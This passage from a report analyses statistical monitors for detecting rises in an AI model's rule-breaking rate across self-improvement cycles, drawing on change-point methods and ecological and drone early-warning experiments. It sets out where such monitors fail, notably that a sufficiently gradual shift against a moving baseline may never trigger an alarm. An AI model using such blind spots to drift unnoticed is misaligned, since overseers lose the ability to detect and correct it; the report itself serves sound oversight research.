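| 5% | 0.0413 | 220 | 335 |

Cutting false alarms a hundredfold increases the detection delay by only half, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the run length. But the delay more than triples when the rise to be detected is one percentage point instead of two.

The formula becomes exact only for very long run lengths, and in this example it overestimates the false-alarm rate. Under a standard refinement for yes-or-no data, a threshold of 9.21 would give fewer than one false alarm per million episodes. A developer that tuned the threshold by simulation could lower it to about 4.2, keep the rate at one false alarm per 10,000 episodes, and detect the rise to 3% after about 270 episodes.

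Choosing the wrong target is a more serious problem. The score of a test designed to detect a 3% rate falls on average at any true rate below about 1.8%, so the test would miss a lasting rise to 1.5% except by chance. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), which uses the same formula to plan a monitor for a drifting classifier, likewise predicts that evidence will stop accumulating if the drift takes an unexpected direction. A developer can run several tests with different targets side by side, but each then needs a somewhat higher threshold.

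The run length also has to suit the volume of data. A developer that runs 100,000 test episodes on each new model would get about ten false alarms per model from a monitor that averages one per 10,000 episodes. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, makes the same point about monitors that check a language model's output token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). A typical response in that study has about 120 tokens, and each is a chance for a false alarm. To keep false alarms to 1% of responses, the monitor can raise one on only about one token in 10,000.

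### Evidence as a bet

CUSUM as described requires exact probabilities for normal behaviour. Newer methods relax this requirement by treating the test as a bet against the null model, which describes normal behaviour. For example, a gambler might start with one unit of money and multiply it by 3 after each episode with a rule-break and by 0.97/0.99 after each clean episode. If 1% of episodes contain a rule-break, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average. Each multiplier is an e-value, a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most one when the null model is true.

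By Ville's inequality, if the gambler starts a fair game with one unit, the chance of ever reaching 100 units is at most 1%, however long the game lasts and however often anyone checks the total. A developer can therefore check it after every episode and stop at any time.

The CUSUM score is the logarithm of a similar fortune, except that the gambler restarts with one unit whenever the fortune drops below one. Restarting makes detection faster, but it removes the lifetime guarantee on false alarms, because a gambler who can restart forever will eventually win enough by luck to trigger one.

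*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) uses e-values to build CUSUM-style tests that don't require a full model of the data. The tests have a guaranteed average run length even when the null model specifies only, for instance, the mean of a score between 0 and 1.

Conformal martingales don't need a known normal rate. They rank each new observation among all those so far. If the source doesn't change and the observations arrive in random order, the newest is equally likely to take any rank, so a gambler who bets on high ranks is playing a fair game. A run of unusually high ranks increases the gambler's winnings, and large winnings are evidence of a change. This suits a developer whose score has no history, but observations made after the change also join the ranking pool. If the change comes early, they soon outnumber the earlier ones, and new observations stop ranking unusually high.

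### What a false-alarm guarantee covers

A monitor with an average run length of 10,000 observations can still raise a false alarm well before the 10,000th. Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, gives the example of independent tests that each have the same small chance of a false alarm. If that chance is one in 10,000, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first 10,000 observations is 63%, and over an endless stream it is 100%. A worse monitor could have the same average if it raised a false alarm immediately half the time and otherwise ran for 20,000 observations.

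A bound on the chance of ever raising a false alarm is a much stronger guarantee than a chosen average run length. No method can combine this bound with a finite average run length, because any chance of never raising an alarm makes the average infinite. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) therefore treats the two as separate goals. Its tests for a chosen average run length also limit early false alarms. With an average run length of 10,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 observations is at most 10%.

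The stronger promise can make detection very slow. A gambler who gets no refills loses money for as long as the rate is normal. In the rule-breaking example, the gambler would need about 7,000 episodes at the higher rate just to recover the losses from 10,000 quiet episodes, and about 70,000 after 100,000 quiet episodes. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that established conformal methods can have this kind of delay. Their method starts a new bet at every observation and divides a fixed budget of false-alarm risk among all the bets, so the delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change. In one of their simulations, the new method was about 350 times as fast for the changes that came latest.

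A third guarantee, between these two, limits the chance of a false alarm over a fixed period. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett, 2026) describes a method for monitoring psychiatric patients through their phones without overwhelming the staff who receive the alerts. The method controls the chance of at least one false alarm in any window of, for example, 14 days, using a threshold found by simulating patients whose behaviour does not change. When tests were run daily at the usual 5% level, the chance of a false alarm over 14 days was clearly above the target. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk by the number of tests, was too strict because successive tests share most of their data, and it missed more real changes.

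A developer's choice depends on what an alarm triggers. If it prompts a few hours of manual review, an occasional false alarm is tolerable and an average run length is a sensible target. If it halts an expensive training run, the developer may prefer to limit the chance of any false alarm during that run.

### When every cycle is a planned change

All of these guarantees depend on the null model being right. In self-improvement, every cycle deliberately changes the AI model, so the obvious null hypothesis, that the rule-breaking rate is exactly what it was, will be false for almost any successor, including a safer one. A test with enough data will reject it whether or not anything has gone wrong.

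Updating a monitor's baseline as the system changes can reduce false alarms, but it limits the time available to detect a lasting shift. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five AI agents that exchanged answers to 50 questions, ten of which had answers that changed over time. When the alarm limits were based on an early stretch of the simulation, the monitor raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned the new answers. These largely disappeared when the limits were based on the most recent 200 steps. But Helm and colleagues prove that such a monitor can detect a lasting shift only until its window has filled with data from after the shift, because the new behaviour has then become the baseline. A developer that compared each model with the previous four would have four cycles in which to detect a shift, and a sufficiently gradual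 change might never trigger an alarm.

CUSUM has the same problem. With a moving baseline, it accumulates evidence of a shift only while the shift is entering the window, and with a fixed baseline it also accumulates legitimate changes. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can detect every harmful drift without flagging some legitimate learning. They prove this only for their own kind of monitor, and the proof assumes stable, independent observations, which their simulation does not produce.

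Another approach is to build the planned change into the null model. *Betting against the simulator* (2026) does this for a simulated medical trial that moves participants between treatments as results come in. A monitor whose predictions used both the treatment and each participant's history raised false alarms in 2% of trials. A version that ignored the history raised them in 95%, because earlier treatments still affected participants. Earlier training similarly continues to affect AI models. To use this method, a developer would need to forecast how much rule-breaking each training change should cause, and a poor forecast would also produce false alarms.

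A tolerance is easier to implement. The developer can test whether the rate is at most 2% instead of whether it is still 1%, so that improvements and small increases fit the null model. Detection takes longer because a rise to 3% provides only 0.0022 nats of evidence per episode against a limit of 2%. It takes about 4,200 episodes instead of 700, but a developer could easily run that many. Someone still has to choose the limit, and a model that stays below it can still have become worse in ways the test does not measure.

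Xie recommends suspending the old calibration when an alarm signals a new regime, then rebuilding it from new data. This is an occasional nuisance in ordinary monitoring, but if each cycle produces a new regime, an operator who follows this advice must recalibrate the monitor for every model and has no baseline that extends across cycles.

### Variation that more tests cannot remove

Two models can also differ by chance, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called the random seed determines these choices. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five models for each combination of base model and dataset, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model had a harmfulness score of either 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

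With 1,000 tests per model, the standard error of each score would be about 0.014. A gap of that size is therefore far too large to be measurement error, and further testing would only confirm that the two models differ. By the earlier formula, a CUSUM with one false alarm per 10,000 tests would detect a rise from 73% to 82% after about 410 tests. The rate would indeed have changed, but only because of a different seed.

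The variance of the measured rate has two parts. If a model breaks rules with probability *p* and the developer tests it *n* times, then

variance of the measured rate = variance between models + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

Running more tests per model reduces only the sampling error. If rates average 1% and vary harmlessly between models with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, raising the number of tests per model from 10,000 to a million lowers the total standard deviation from 0.51 to 0.50 points.

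The test should therefore treat each model, rather than each episode, as one observation. If the harmless variation is roughly normal and a shift moves the rate by *d* of its standard deviations, each model provides *d*²/2 nats of evidence. At one false alarm per 100 cycles, detecting the shift takes about 4.6/(*d*²/2) cycles. A rise from 1% to 1.5% is one standard deviation and takes about nine cycles to detect, however many tests the developer runs on each model. A rise to 2% takes two or three cycles, and a rise to 3% should show in the first new model, so large shifts are detectable even in the short series that developers have.

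These figures assume that the developer knows how much harmless variation to expect, and the published evidence on this varies widely. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Of three runs that differed only in the seed, two scored near 76 and one scored 68.7. This gap was bigger than any produced by changing the data or method. The paper suggests that roughly one run in three fails this way, but with only three runs, the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 91%. Other measures barely differed between the runs, and all three models reasoned entirely in Greek.

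*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found much less variation. It repeated one fine-tuning procedure five times, each time on a new sample of documents from the same pool, and the behaviour rates varied little compared with the differences of 0.3 to 0.6 that the paper was studying. Each rate came from only about 200 to 245 answers, so some of that small spread is measurement error. The five runs also cover only one setting on one model.

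A developer would have to measure the variation for its own models and tests by repeating the same training recipe several times. Doing this is cheap for a small fine-tune but very expensive for a frontier model. Smaller versions of the training process could give a rough estimate, if the variation is similar at full scale.

A change-point test that ignores how the data are grouped can give many false alarms. Song simulated series of 120 values with no change but a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring values. A test that judged significance by shuffling individual values gave false alarms in 49% of the series. Shuffling intact blocks of 20 values reduced this to 4.5%, but left only six blocks to rearrange, and the test then detected 22% of real shifts. When the data are episodes from nine models, the natural block is all the episodes from one model.

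### False alarms in practice

Several studies from 2026 measured how often monitors for machine learning raise alarms when nothing has changed. Repeating an ordinary test is the simplest way to get too many false alarms. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) monitored an AI judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. A statistical test at the 5% level, repeated after every new observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of unchanged streams on one dataset and 67% on another. Li describes this procedure as the industry default. Searching past data for the most likely date of a change also increases false alarms. In Song's simulations, thresholds that gave about 5% false alarms at a fixed date gave 30% to 51% when the test searched all candidate dates.

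The Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, gave false alarms in 8% and 3% of the streams on Li's two datasets after tuning on 60 unchanged streams. When Li replaced the judge with a slightly more lenient model, the test detected the switch in only 8% and 40% of runs. A test based on e-values needed no tuning streams, gave false alarms in about 3% of streams, and detected the same switch in 97% and 83% of runs.

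The study also matters for self-improvement because the evaluator may change along with the model. Li has the current judge repeatedly score a fixed set of 200 examples with human scores. Changes in the monitored system cannot affect these examples, so any shift in the judge's scores on them must come from the judge. The checks have to be frequent. On the first dataset, with 50 examples and one check per 20 items, the procedure wrongly attributed 48 of 60 artificial changes in the judge to the system.

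*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) compared detectors that companies use to check whether incoming data still resemble the training data. Each day for 30 days, a detector received a random batch from the same census dataset that served as its reference, so every alarm was false. The table gives the number of days with an alarm, averaged over five repetitions.

| Records per day | Population stability index | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Classifier |
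|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The population stability index sorts each feature's values into ten bins and measures how much the share of records in each bin has changed. With 50 records, each bin holds about five, and chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18 per feature. The usual alarm threshold is 0.2, and the monitor watched many features at once, so chance could push some of them over it. The same threshold works well with 300 records, so the problem is using one fixed threshold for every batch size.

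A detector with few false alarms is useful only if it also catches real changes. One of Singh's other detectors, the maximum mean discrepancy test, averaged less than half a day of false alarms but detected almost none of the artificial drifts. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did best, detecting up to 90% of drift days when the drift was large. Its false-alarm figures call for some caution because Singh writes that a correction for multiple tests greatly reduced false alarms, but the complete tables list identical counts with and without the correction.

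Some detectors could not be tuned to avoid both false alarms and missed changes. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, ran common drift detectors on streams of 20,000 observations and tried to tune each to raise no false alarms on unchanging data. DDM and EDDM, which monitor a model's errors, raised false alarms at every setting Oda tried. Page–Hinkley reached zero only at a threshold that missed every example of one type of real change. A detector based on conformal martingales was much faster than most on large changes, but its tuning did not carry over to new data. It raised false alarms on two of five new unchanged streams at every threshold up to 10,000. Oda attributes the instability to the way this version reweights its data to allow for harmless shifts. Oda's own method had no false alarms and no misses, but Oda also designed the benchmark.

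### Late alarms and missing baselines

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested whether the quality of a model's replies gives warning before its accuracy falls. Language models often do worse on a task when their own earlier replies remain in the conversation. Şenol replayed finished sessions as a stream that switched from sessions without those replies to sessions with them, and applied detectors with a 5% false-alarm rate. The best configuration had a detection rate of 6.7%, hardly better than chance. Some measures moved the wrong way, with replies becoming more alike and more coherent as accuracy fell.

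In a second experiment, models had to track a budget or an inventory over 100 turns. Their accuracy fell from about 60% to about 10% within 20 turns, even in conversations where the questions never became harder. Those conversations were supposed to define normal behaviour, so most configurations had no threshold for accuracy itself that met the 5% target. A developer whose earliest recorded cycles already contained a growing fault would face the same problem.

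Şenol then gave the models a correct summary of the task at each turn, which prevented the collapse, so the only remaining changes were the planned ones in difficulty. One CUSUM on accuracy, with a threshold tuned on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, raised no false alarms in that model's 12 conversations without a planned change. With the same threshold, it raised three false alarms in 12 such conversations on Meta's Llama-3 70B. These are older models, but the result illustrates a general risk in reusing one model's threshold on its successor.

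Combining data helped more than changing the detector. In Şenol's simulations, a monitor of one conversation could reliably detect a drop in accuracy only if it was about 50 percentage points or larger. Combining six conversations lowered that threshold to 20 points, and combining 18 lowered it to 10. A developer can combine many conversations with one model, but it has no comparable number of parallel self-improvement histories to combine.

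Itkin's study of hallucination in language models compares the delays of real detectors with the theoretical minimum, using 2,700 generated texts in which people had marked the false passages. Itkin estimated that each token after a hallucination begins carries about 3.5 nats of information, so with one false alarm per 100 tokens the minimum delay should be about ln(100)/3.5 = 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens and caught only about 30% of onsets. Counting each miss as a delay to the end of the text raises the average delay to between 56 and 66 tokens.

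Much of the gap arises because the detectors compress 33 measurements into one score that retains less than a quarter of the information. The formula gives the delay for an ideal score, and a developer's rule-breaking rate may lose just as much information about a model's behaviour. The detectors also missed most onsets despite a high permitted false-alarm rate of one per 100 tokens, or about one false alarm in a typical correct response of 120 tokens.

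A monitor that has never raised a false alarm may still have a high false-alarm rate. Oda found no false alarms in 40 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 9%. Şenol gives the 95% upper limit after *n* unchanged streams without an alarm as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 22% for 12 streams. If self-improvement cycles are treated as independent trials, the same formula gives an upper limit of 28% per cycle after nine unchanged cycles without an alarm. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 such cycles.

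## Controlled experiments on populations, lakes and drones

Experimenters can test warning methods on real shifts by causing the shifts on purpose. They push a population, a lake or a machine towards a threshold and leave a similar one alone. If a signal appears only in the system they push, it is probably a response to the approaching shift.

### Water fleas, yeast and cyanobacteria

In an early test, Drake and Griffen (2010, *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*) slowly worsened conditions for laboratory populations of water fleas until they died out, and kept reference populations under constant conditions. Four statistical indicators gave evidence of the approaching transition up to 110 days, or about eight generations, ahead. Combining indicators into two composite indices improved the predictions.

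The water fleas' numbers were still settling when the experiment began, which obscured the warning signals unless Drake and Griffen compared the declining populations with the stable reference populations. They concluded that a monitor needs reliable baseline data from before the deterioration starts. A developer that began recording when AI systems first took over research tasks would also be recording a process that had not yet settled.

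Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, point out that the populations in the water-flea test probably dwindled smoothly to nothing instead of collapsing at a fold, and that the experiment did not locate the threshold directly. They chose budding yeast to overcome both problems.

Yeast cells break down sucrose outside their walls, so each cell benefits from sugar that its neighbours release. A moderately dense population therefore grows faster than a sparse one. Each day, Dai and colleagues moved a small fraction of every population into fresh medium. At a dilution factor of 750, one cell in 750 was moved, so the population had to grow 750-fold in a day to maintain its size. Populations that started above a critical density settled at a steady level, while those that started below it went extinct.

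Dai and colleagues repeated this at eight dilution factors and mapped the steady density (the valley floor in the earlier picture) and the critical density (the ridge). The two moved closer together as the dilution factor rose. Populations could still survive at a factor of 1,600, but at a somewhat higher factor the two densities met and every population collapsed. A one-day salt shock confirmed the loss of resilience, since populations at low dilution factors recovered and those at higher factors died out.

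To look for warning signals, the team held at least 46 populations at each dilution factor and measured their densities for five days. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, began to rise at a factor of about 1,000 and had more than quadrupled near the threshold. The autocorrelation time, a measure of how long fluctuations last, rose from under two days to more than a week. For daily measurements, this corresponds to a lag-1 autocorrelation rising from below 0.61 to above 0.87. Most of this rise came later, at factors above 1,200. Other researchers had proposed skewness, which measures how lopsided the fluctuations are, as a signal, but it did not change systematically.

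The experiment used replicate populations instead of a long time series. Five days of data from one population contain four pairs of successive values, so an autocorrelation of 0.61 would have a standard error of about 0.40. Pooling 46 populations gives 184 pairs and reduces the error to about 0.06. Replicates also make it easy to remove a trend by subtracting each day's average across all the populations. A developer with a single history of self-improvement cannot pool replicates or remove a trend this way.

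This experiment held conditions constant, so it could not measure lead time. A follow-up by Dai, Korolev and Gore (2015), *Relation between stability and resilience determines the performance of early warning signals*, made conditions worse each day. For one group of populations, the dilution factor started at 500 and rose by 10% a day. At that rate it would pass 1,600 after about 12 days. Another group received 20% less sucrose each day. A control group stayed at a dilution factor of 500.

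Both stressed groups collapsed within a few weeks. Under rising dilution, variation and autocorrelation time increased substantially at least three days before the estimated tipping point, while neither showed a trend in the controls. However, only the trend in variation was statistically significant, with a Kendall's tau of 0.71 under rising dilution and 0.59 under falling sucrose, compared with 0.27 and 0.09 for autocorrelation time. A monitor that relied on the autocorrelation trend alone would have given no clear warning, even with replicates, controls and a known threshold.

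The sucrose group gave weaker signals because its recovery slowed less as the danger grew. Dai and colleagues distinguish between how fast a population recovers from a small disturbance and how large a disturbance it can survive. In the picture of the valley, these are the steepness around the valley floor and the distance to the ridge. Early-warning signals respond to the steepness, but the danger depends at least as much on the distance. Raising the dilution factor flattened the valley quickly as the ridge moved closer. Cutting the sucrose flattened it less for the same loss of distance, so there was less warning of the same danger.

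When two conditions change at once, the relationship between recovery speed and resilience can disappear completely, and a population can recover faster from small disturbances while becoming easier to tip into collapse. Self-improvement may well be such a case, because a single cycle can change the training data, the reward scheme and the review process together. A developer that saw faults disappear quickly from one model to the next could not conclude that a large fault would also disappear.

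A system's recovery from a disturbance is easier to interpret than the fluctuations it produces. In *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012) measured recovery in cyanobacteria, photosynthetic microbes that stop growing if the light is too strong. A dense population survives by shading its own members, but collapses when the light exceeds a critical level. Over a wide range of conditions, the population recovered more slowly from small disturbances as it came closer to that level, and autocorrelation in its ordinary fluctuations rose. Veraart and colleagues warn that chance makes the timing of a collapse unpredictable, and suggest using the indicators to rank systems from resilient to fragile.

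*Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population* followed light-stressed cyanobacteria through collapse and recovery, and found that the two paths differed. It also found that the organisms' adaptation to stress can make their behaviour differ drastically from what theory predicts. Similarly, a threshold measured on one AI model might not apply to a successor that differs from it.

### A whole lake changes its food web

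Laboratory populations live in uniform conditions, without weather or other species. Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tested the signals on Peter Lake in Michigan, where small plankton-eating fish dominated the food web. Over two summers they added 42 adult largemouth bass, a predator, to the about 39 already there. In 2009 the bass produced about 1,300 young. Neighbouring Paul Lake, where adult bass already dominated, received no new fish and served as the reference.

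The researchers expected bass to eat the small fish or drive them into hiding, allowing larger water fleas to spread. The fleas would then graze on the algae and cause swings in algae numbers. To track the algae, the team measured chlorophyll daily during the summers of 2008 to 2010, and floating sensors added a measurement every five minutes. The researchers calculated variance and recovery rate from the most recent 28 daily values. Windows shorter than about 20 days gave noisy results.

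In Peter Lake, the estimated recovery rate stayed close to zero for most of July 2009 and again until late July 2010. Variance was high for much of the same period, and slow fluctuations grew stronger relative to fast ones. Paul Lake showed no comparable changes. By mid-August 2010, the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of plankton. Carpenter and colleagues therefore report a warning more than a year before the transition was complete.

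That lead time is measured to the end of the shift. The food web was already reorganising when the signals appeared, and Carpenter and colleagues write that the warnings were discernible "while a transition was underway". The indicators therefore detected the shift early but did not anticipate it. The algae's swings may also account for part of the signal. Carpenter and colleagues calculated the indicators directly from the daily values, and a slow swing raises both variance and autocorrelation within a 28-day window whether or not recovery has slowed.

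The reference lake rules out some other explanations. The two lakes lie side by side and have the same weather, so a hot summer or heavy rain should have affected both. A test for nonlinear behaviour, which first removed the patterns that simpler processes could produce, was significant for Peter Lake (*p* = 0.011) but not for Paul Lake (*p* = 0.184). The experiment shows that the signals can appear in a natural ecosystem, but with only one lake of each kind, it cannot provide a miss rate or a false-alarm rate.

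Later experiments added fertiliser to lakes to produce algal blooms. *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation* (Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) compared many places in a lake at the same time instead of following one place over time. Variance between places and the similarity of neighbouring places changed before a bloom, with no such change in an unfertilised lake. This approach is attractive when no long time series is available, and a developer might similarly compare many tasks or research teams at one moment. In another whole-lake experiment, however, spatial indicators did not change consistently before the bloom, while the standard deviation over time did for three of four variables.

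### Stopping an algal bloom

A warning is useful only if acting on it helps. The ecologist Michael Pace and colleagues tested whether it does in a trial that the University of Virginia (2017) described. They set limits for the indicators in advance, gradually enriched one lake with nutrients, as runoff from farms or a city might, and stopped when the measurements exceeded the limits. A second lake received nutrients throughout, and a third received none.

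Algal growth in the first lake soon declined, and conditions there became similar to those in the lake without added nutrients. A large bloom formed in the lake that the team continued to enrich, more than two weeks after the warning. The researchers chose the limits beforehand and acted as the data arrived, so the trial avoids the hindsight of analyses that end a data series just before a known collapse.

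Each treatment used only one lake, so differences between the lakes could have contributed to the result. The trial also had no lake where nutrient additions stopped on an arbitrary date, so it does not show that waiting for a statistical signal works better than limiting total fertiliser. According to the University of Virginia, Pace thought it would be better for lake managers to reduce nutrients from the start so that blooms do not occur at all.

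Success also depended on having an intervention that worked quickly. Carpenter and colleagues note that in models, prompt action after a warning reverses some regime shifts but not others. The nearest equivalent in self-improvement would be to reject a new model and return to the previous one. This would remove the cause only if the fault was confined to the new model and had not already spread to shared code or training data.

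Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes*, extended this work to six whole-lake nutrient additions. They looked for the warnings with quickest detection, the family of sequential methods that includes CUSUM. This combines the two approaches to monitoring by using theory to identify which statistic should change before a shift and a sequential test to determine whether it has changed.

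### Drones with damaged propellers

Drones, unlike lakes and yeast, have a controller that monitors and corrects their behaviour, which makes them a closer, though still distant, comparison for AI systems under human oversight. In *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025), van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues damaged the propellers of small four-rotor drones in steps and looked for critical slowing down in flight. The journal version, *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems*, appeared in 2026.

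In the drone study, loss of control means that a small disturbance makes the drone unstable and the controller cannot recover it in time. This is narrower than loss of control of AI. The drone's controller is a fixed program, and the drone does not build its successor.

A damaged propeller makes the drone vibrate. The accelerometer picks up the vibration, and the controller responds by changing rotor speed abruptly, which can make the instability worse. At about 30% blade damage, the autonomous drone consistently shot upwards out of control. At 15%, this happened occasionally during demanding manoeuvres. At 10%, the drone followed its path almost as closely as an undamaged one, so its visible performance did not reveal the problem.

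The researchers analysed 247 flights of about a minute each: 50 without damage, 105 with 10% damage and 92 with 15%. They damaged one propeller at a time and tested all four positions. The drone hovered, flew circles at two speeds or moved between the corners of an imaginary box, and in some flights a large fan added wind.

They chose rotor speed as the variable to monitor because it reflects the controller's output and is also the input that moves the drone. The calculation had four steps:

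1. Record the speed of each rotor and reduce the data to 500 measurements a second.
2. Subtract a moving average of three measurements to remove slow changes.
3. Calculate the lag-1 autocorrelation in a sliding window of 300 measurements, which lasts 0.6 seconds.
4. Take the median of these values for each rotor in each flight.

Each window therefore contains more than the roughly 220 observations needed, by the earlier calculation, to distinguish an autocorrelation of 0.5 from one of 0.7. A drone produces 220 observations in less than half a second, while half-yearly self-improvement cycles would take 110 years to produce as many.

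The researchers chose a window length that put autocorrelation at around 0.5 in undamaged flight. It typically rose by only 0.006 with 10% damage and by 0.027 with 15%. The 0.027 rise is slightly larger than the spread of the middle half of the undamaged values. Autocorrelation remained far below 1 even at a damage level where the drone sometimes flew away, so a monitor set to trigger when it approached 1 would have missed the danger.

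Damage to the rear rotors raised autocorrelation more than damage to the front ones, most likely because the battery sits at the back and makes the rear rotors work harder. The rise from 10% damage to a front rotor was not statistically significant.

The higher autocorrelation could reflect slower recovery, but vibration from a damaged propeller could also cause it by making successive disturbances resemble each other. Most of the increase came from the damaged rotor itself, which fits either explanation. Van Beers and colleagues support the slower-recovery explanation with simulations of a simple controlled system, in which autocorrelation rose as they moved the controller's settings towards a known point of instability.

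They also flew a second drone 120 times with control software that relied less on the accelerometer. Autocorrelation again rose with damage, but this drone tolerated much more of it. A human pilot could hover the drone even with 55% damage. An alarm threshold tuned on one controller may therefore be of little use for another, as Şenol found with language models.

### From probability of superiority to hits and false alarms

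Van Beers and colleagues summarise the difference between damaged and undamaged flights by the probability of superiority, which is the chance that a randomly chosen autocorrelation value from a damaged flight is higher than a randomly chosen one from an undamaged flight, with ties counting as half. An indicator that does no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The results were 0.59 for 10% damage and 0.76 for 15%.

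A probability of superiority of 0.76 means that someone who knows that one of two flights involved damage would pick the right one 76% of the time using the indicator. It does not mean that a monitor would detect 76% of damaged drones, because a monitor has to assess one flight at a time against a threshold. The probability of superiority equals the hit rate averaged over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, most of which would be unacceptable in practice.

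Estimating the hit rate at a particular threshold requires an assumption about how the values are distributed. If both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, a probability of superiority of 0.59 means their averages are 0.32 standard deviations apart, and 0.76 means they are 1.0 apart. The table gives the resulting estimates for a monitor that uses one rotor's median from one flight.

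| False-alarm rate in undamaged flights | Hit rate at 10% damage | Hit rate at 15% damage |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 26% |
| 10% | 17% | 39% |
| 20% | 30% | 56% |

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor would miss about three-quarters of the cases with 15% damage and would barely do better than chance on those with 10% damage. The true hit rates at strict thresholds may be somewhat higher, because the damaged flights varied more than the undamaged ones. Pooling all four rotors also weakens the indicator, since three of them are undamaged in every flight.

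Under the same assumptions, a monitor that averaged seven independent readings could detect 15% damage 80% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate. Detecting 10% damage equally well would take about 60 readings. A drone can make that many flights in a day, though averaging the readings only works if its condition stays the same. An AI developer could repeat tests on one model just as easily, but averaging over successive models would combine results from different systems.

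The reported precision also depends on treating the four rotor medians from each flight as independent, which turns 247 flights into 988 values. But rotors on the same drone share the wind, the task and the battery. In the worst case, where the four medians always moved together, the margins of error would double. The interval for 10% damage would then widen from 0.54–0.63 to about 0.50–0.68, just reaching chance level, while the result for 15% damage would still be clearly distinguishable from chance. The mix of tasks also differed, with hovering making up 20% of the undamaged flights and 33% of those at 15% damage.

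None of the 247 flights ended in a crash, so the study measures how well autocorrelation separates damaged from undamaged drones that are still flying. It does not measure how often an alarm precedes a crash or how much warning a pilot would get. The researchers calculated the indicator after the flights, although the method is simple enough to run in real time.

Van Beers and colleagues name several limits. The indicator is relative, so it needs a record of healthy behaviour for comparison. If the supposedly healthy system is already close to instability, it may fail before the indicator changes meaningfully. A rise in the indicator shows that stability has decreased, but not how far away the threshold is or what caused the change, so an operator may not know what to repair. Someone also has to find a variable that carries the signal and measure it often and accurately enough.

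These limits are tolerable for a drone because the operator can land it and inspect the propellers. A developer could pause a self-improvement cycle after a similar alarm, but could not look for the damage as directly. It is also unclear which variable the developer should monitor. By analogy with rotor speed, a natural candidate would be the corrections that human reviewers make, though that measure is ambiguous.

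### Measuring in bursts

Continuous monitoring at high frequency is expensive and sometimes impossible. Delecroix, van Nes and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring resilience in bursts*, therefore tested short bursts of intensive measurement separated by long gaps. They calculated the variance and autocorrelation within each burst and fitted a line through the results to see whether they rose from one burst to the next. To judge whether a rise could be due to chance, they repeated the analysis on many artificial versions of each burst with similar fluctuations.

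Delecroix and colleagues ran their main test on a simulated stock of grazed plants. The grazing rate rose over 8,000 days until the stock was close to collapse. The standard sliding-window method detected all 100 simulated declines when it had a measurement for every day. They report that bursts containing only 1,000 measurements in total performed similarly, with equally few false alarms. Splitting these measurements among eight bursts instead of two lowered the detection rate by 8% for variance and 12% for autocorrelation, because each burst became shorter.

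Other ways of using 1,000 measurements worked less well. Taking them on consecutive days near the end covered only a small part of the decline, so there was little change to detect. Spreading them evenly over the full period left gaps so long that the autocorrelation between neighbouring values largely disappeared, although variance was much less affected. Bursts keep measurements close together but still allow comparison of conditions that are far apart.

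Sampling in bursts saves data only through the gaps between bursts, since each burst still needs enough data for a reliable estimate. Bursts also cannot strengthen a weak signal. In a detailed simulation of the Atlantic ocean circulation, the complete data showed only faint signs of the coming collapse, and the bursts showed no clearer ones.

Delecroix and colleagues also applied the method to one patient with recurrent depression, who had answered questions about mood up to ten times a day for 239 days. During the study, doctors gradually reduced the patient's antidepressants without the patient knowing when. Symptoms shifted markedly on day 127. The 829 sets of answers from before the shift showed a significant rise in the variance of negative feelings (*p* = 0.01). Two bursts totalling 120 sets of answers, 86% fewer than the full 829, were enough to detect the rise. Detecting it took 160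 sets with three bursts and 180 with four.

The researchers chose these bursts knowing when the relapse had occurred. In real use, a shift might happen during a gap, or the second burst might come too early to show any change. More frequent bursts reduce this risk, but each contains less data if the total amount of data is fixed. The patient's medication also changed gradually, which made a gradual loss of stability plausible. Delecroix and colleagues caution that one cannot always expect such a loss before a depressive episode.

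A developer could apply the method by monitoring each new model intensively for a few weeks, introducing small disturbances and comparing the results with those from earlier models. This would cost far less than permanent monitoring and might reveal that successive models recover more slowly. But it would measure only how each model recovers, not whether a fault fades from one model to the next.

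### Conditions behind the successes

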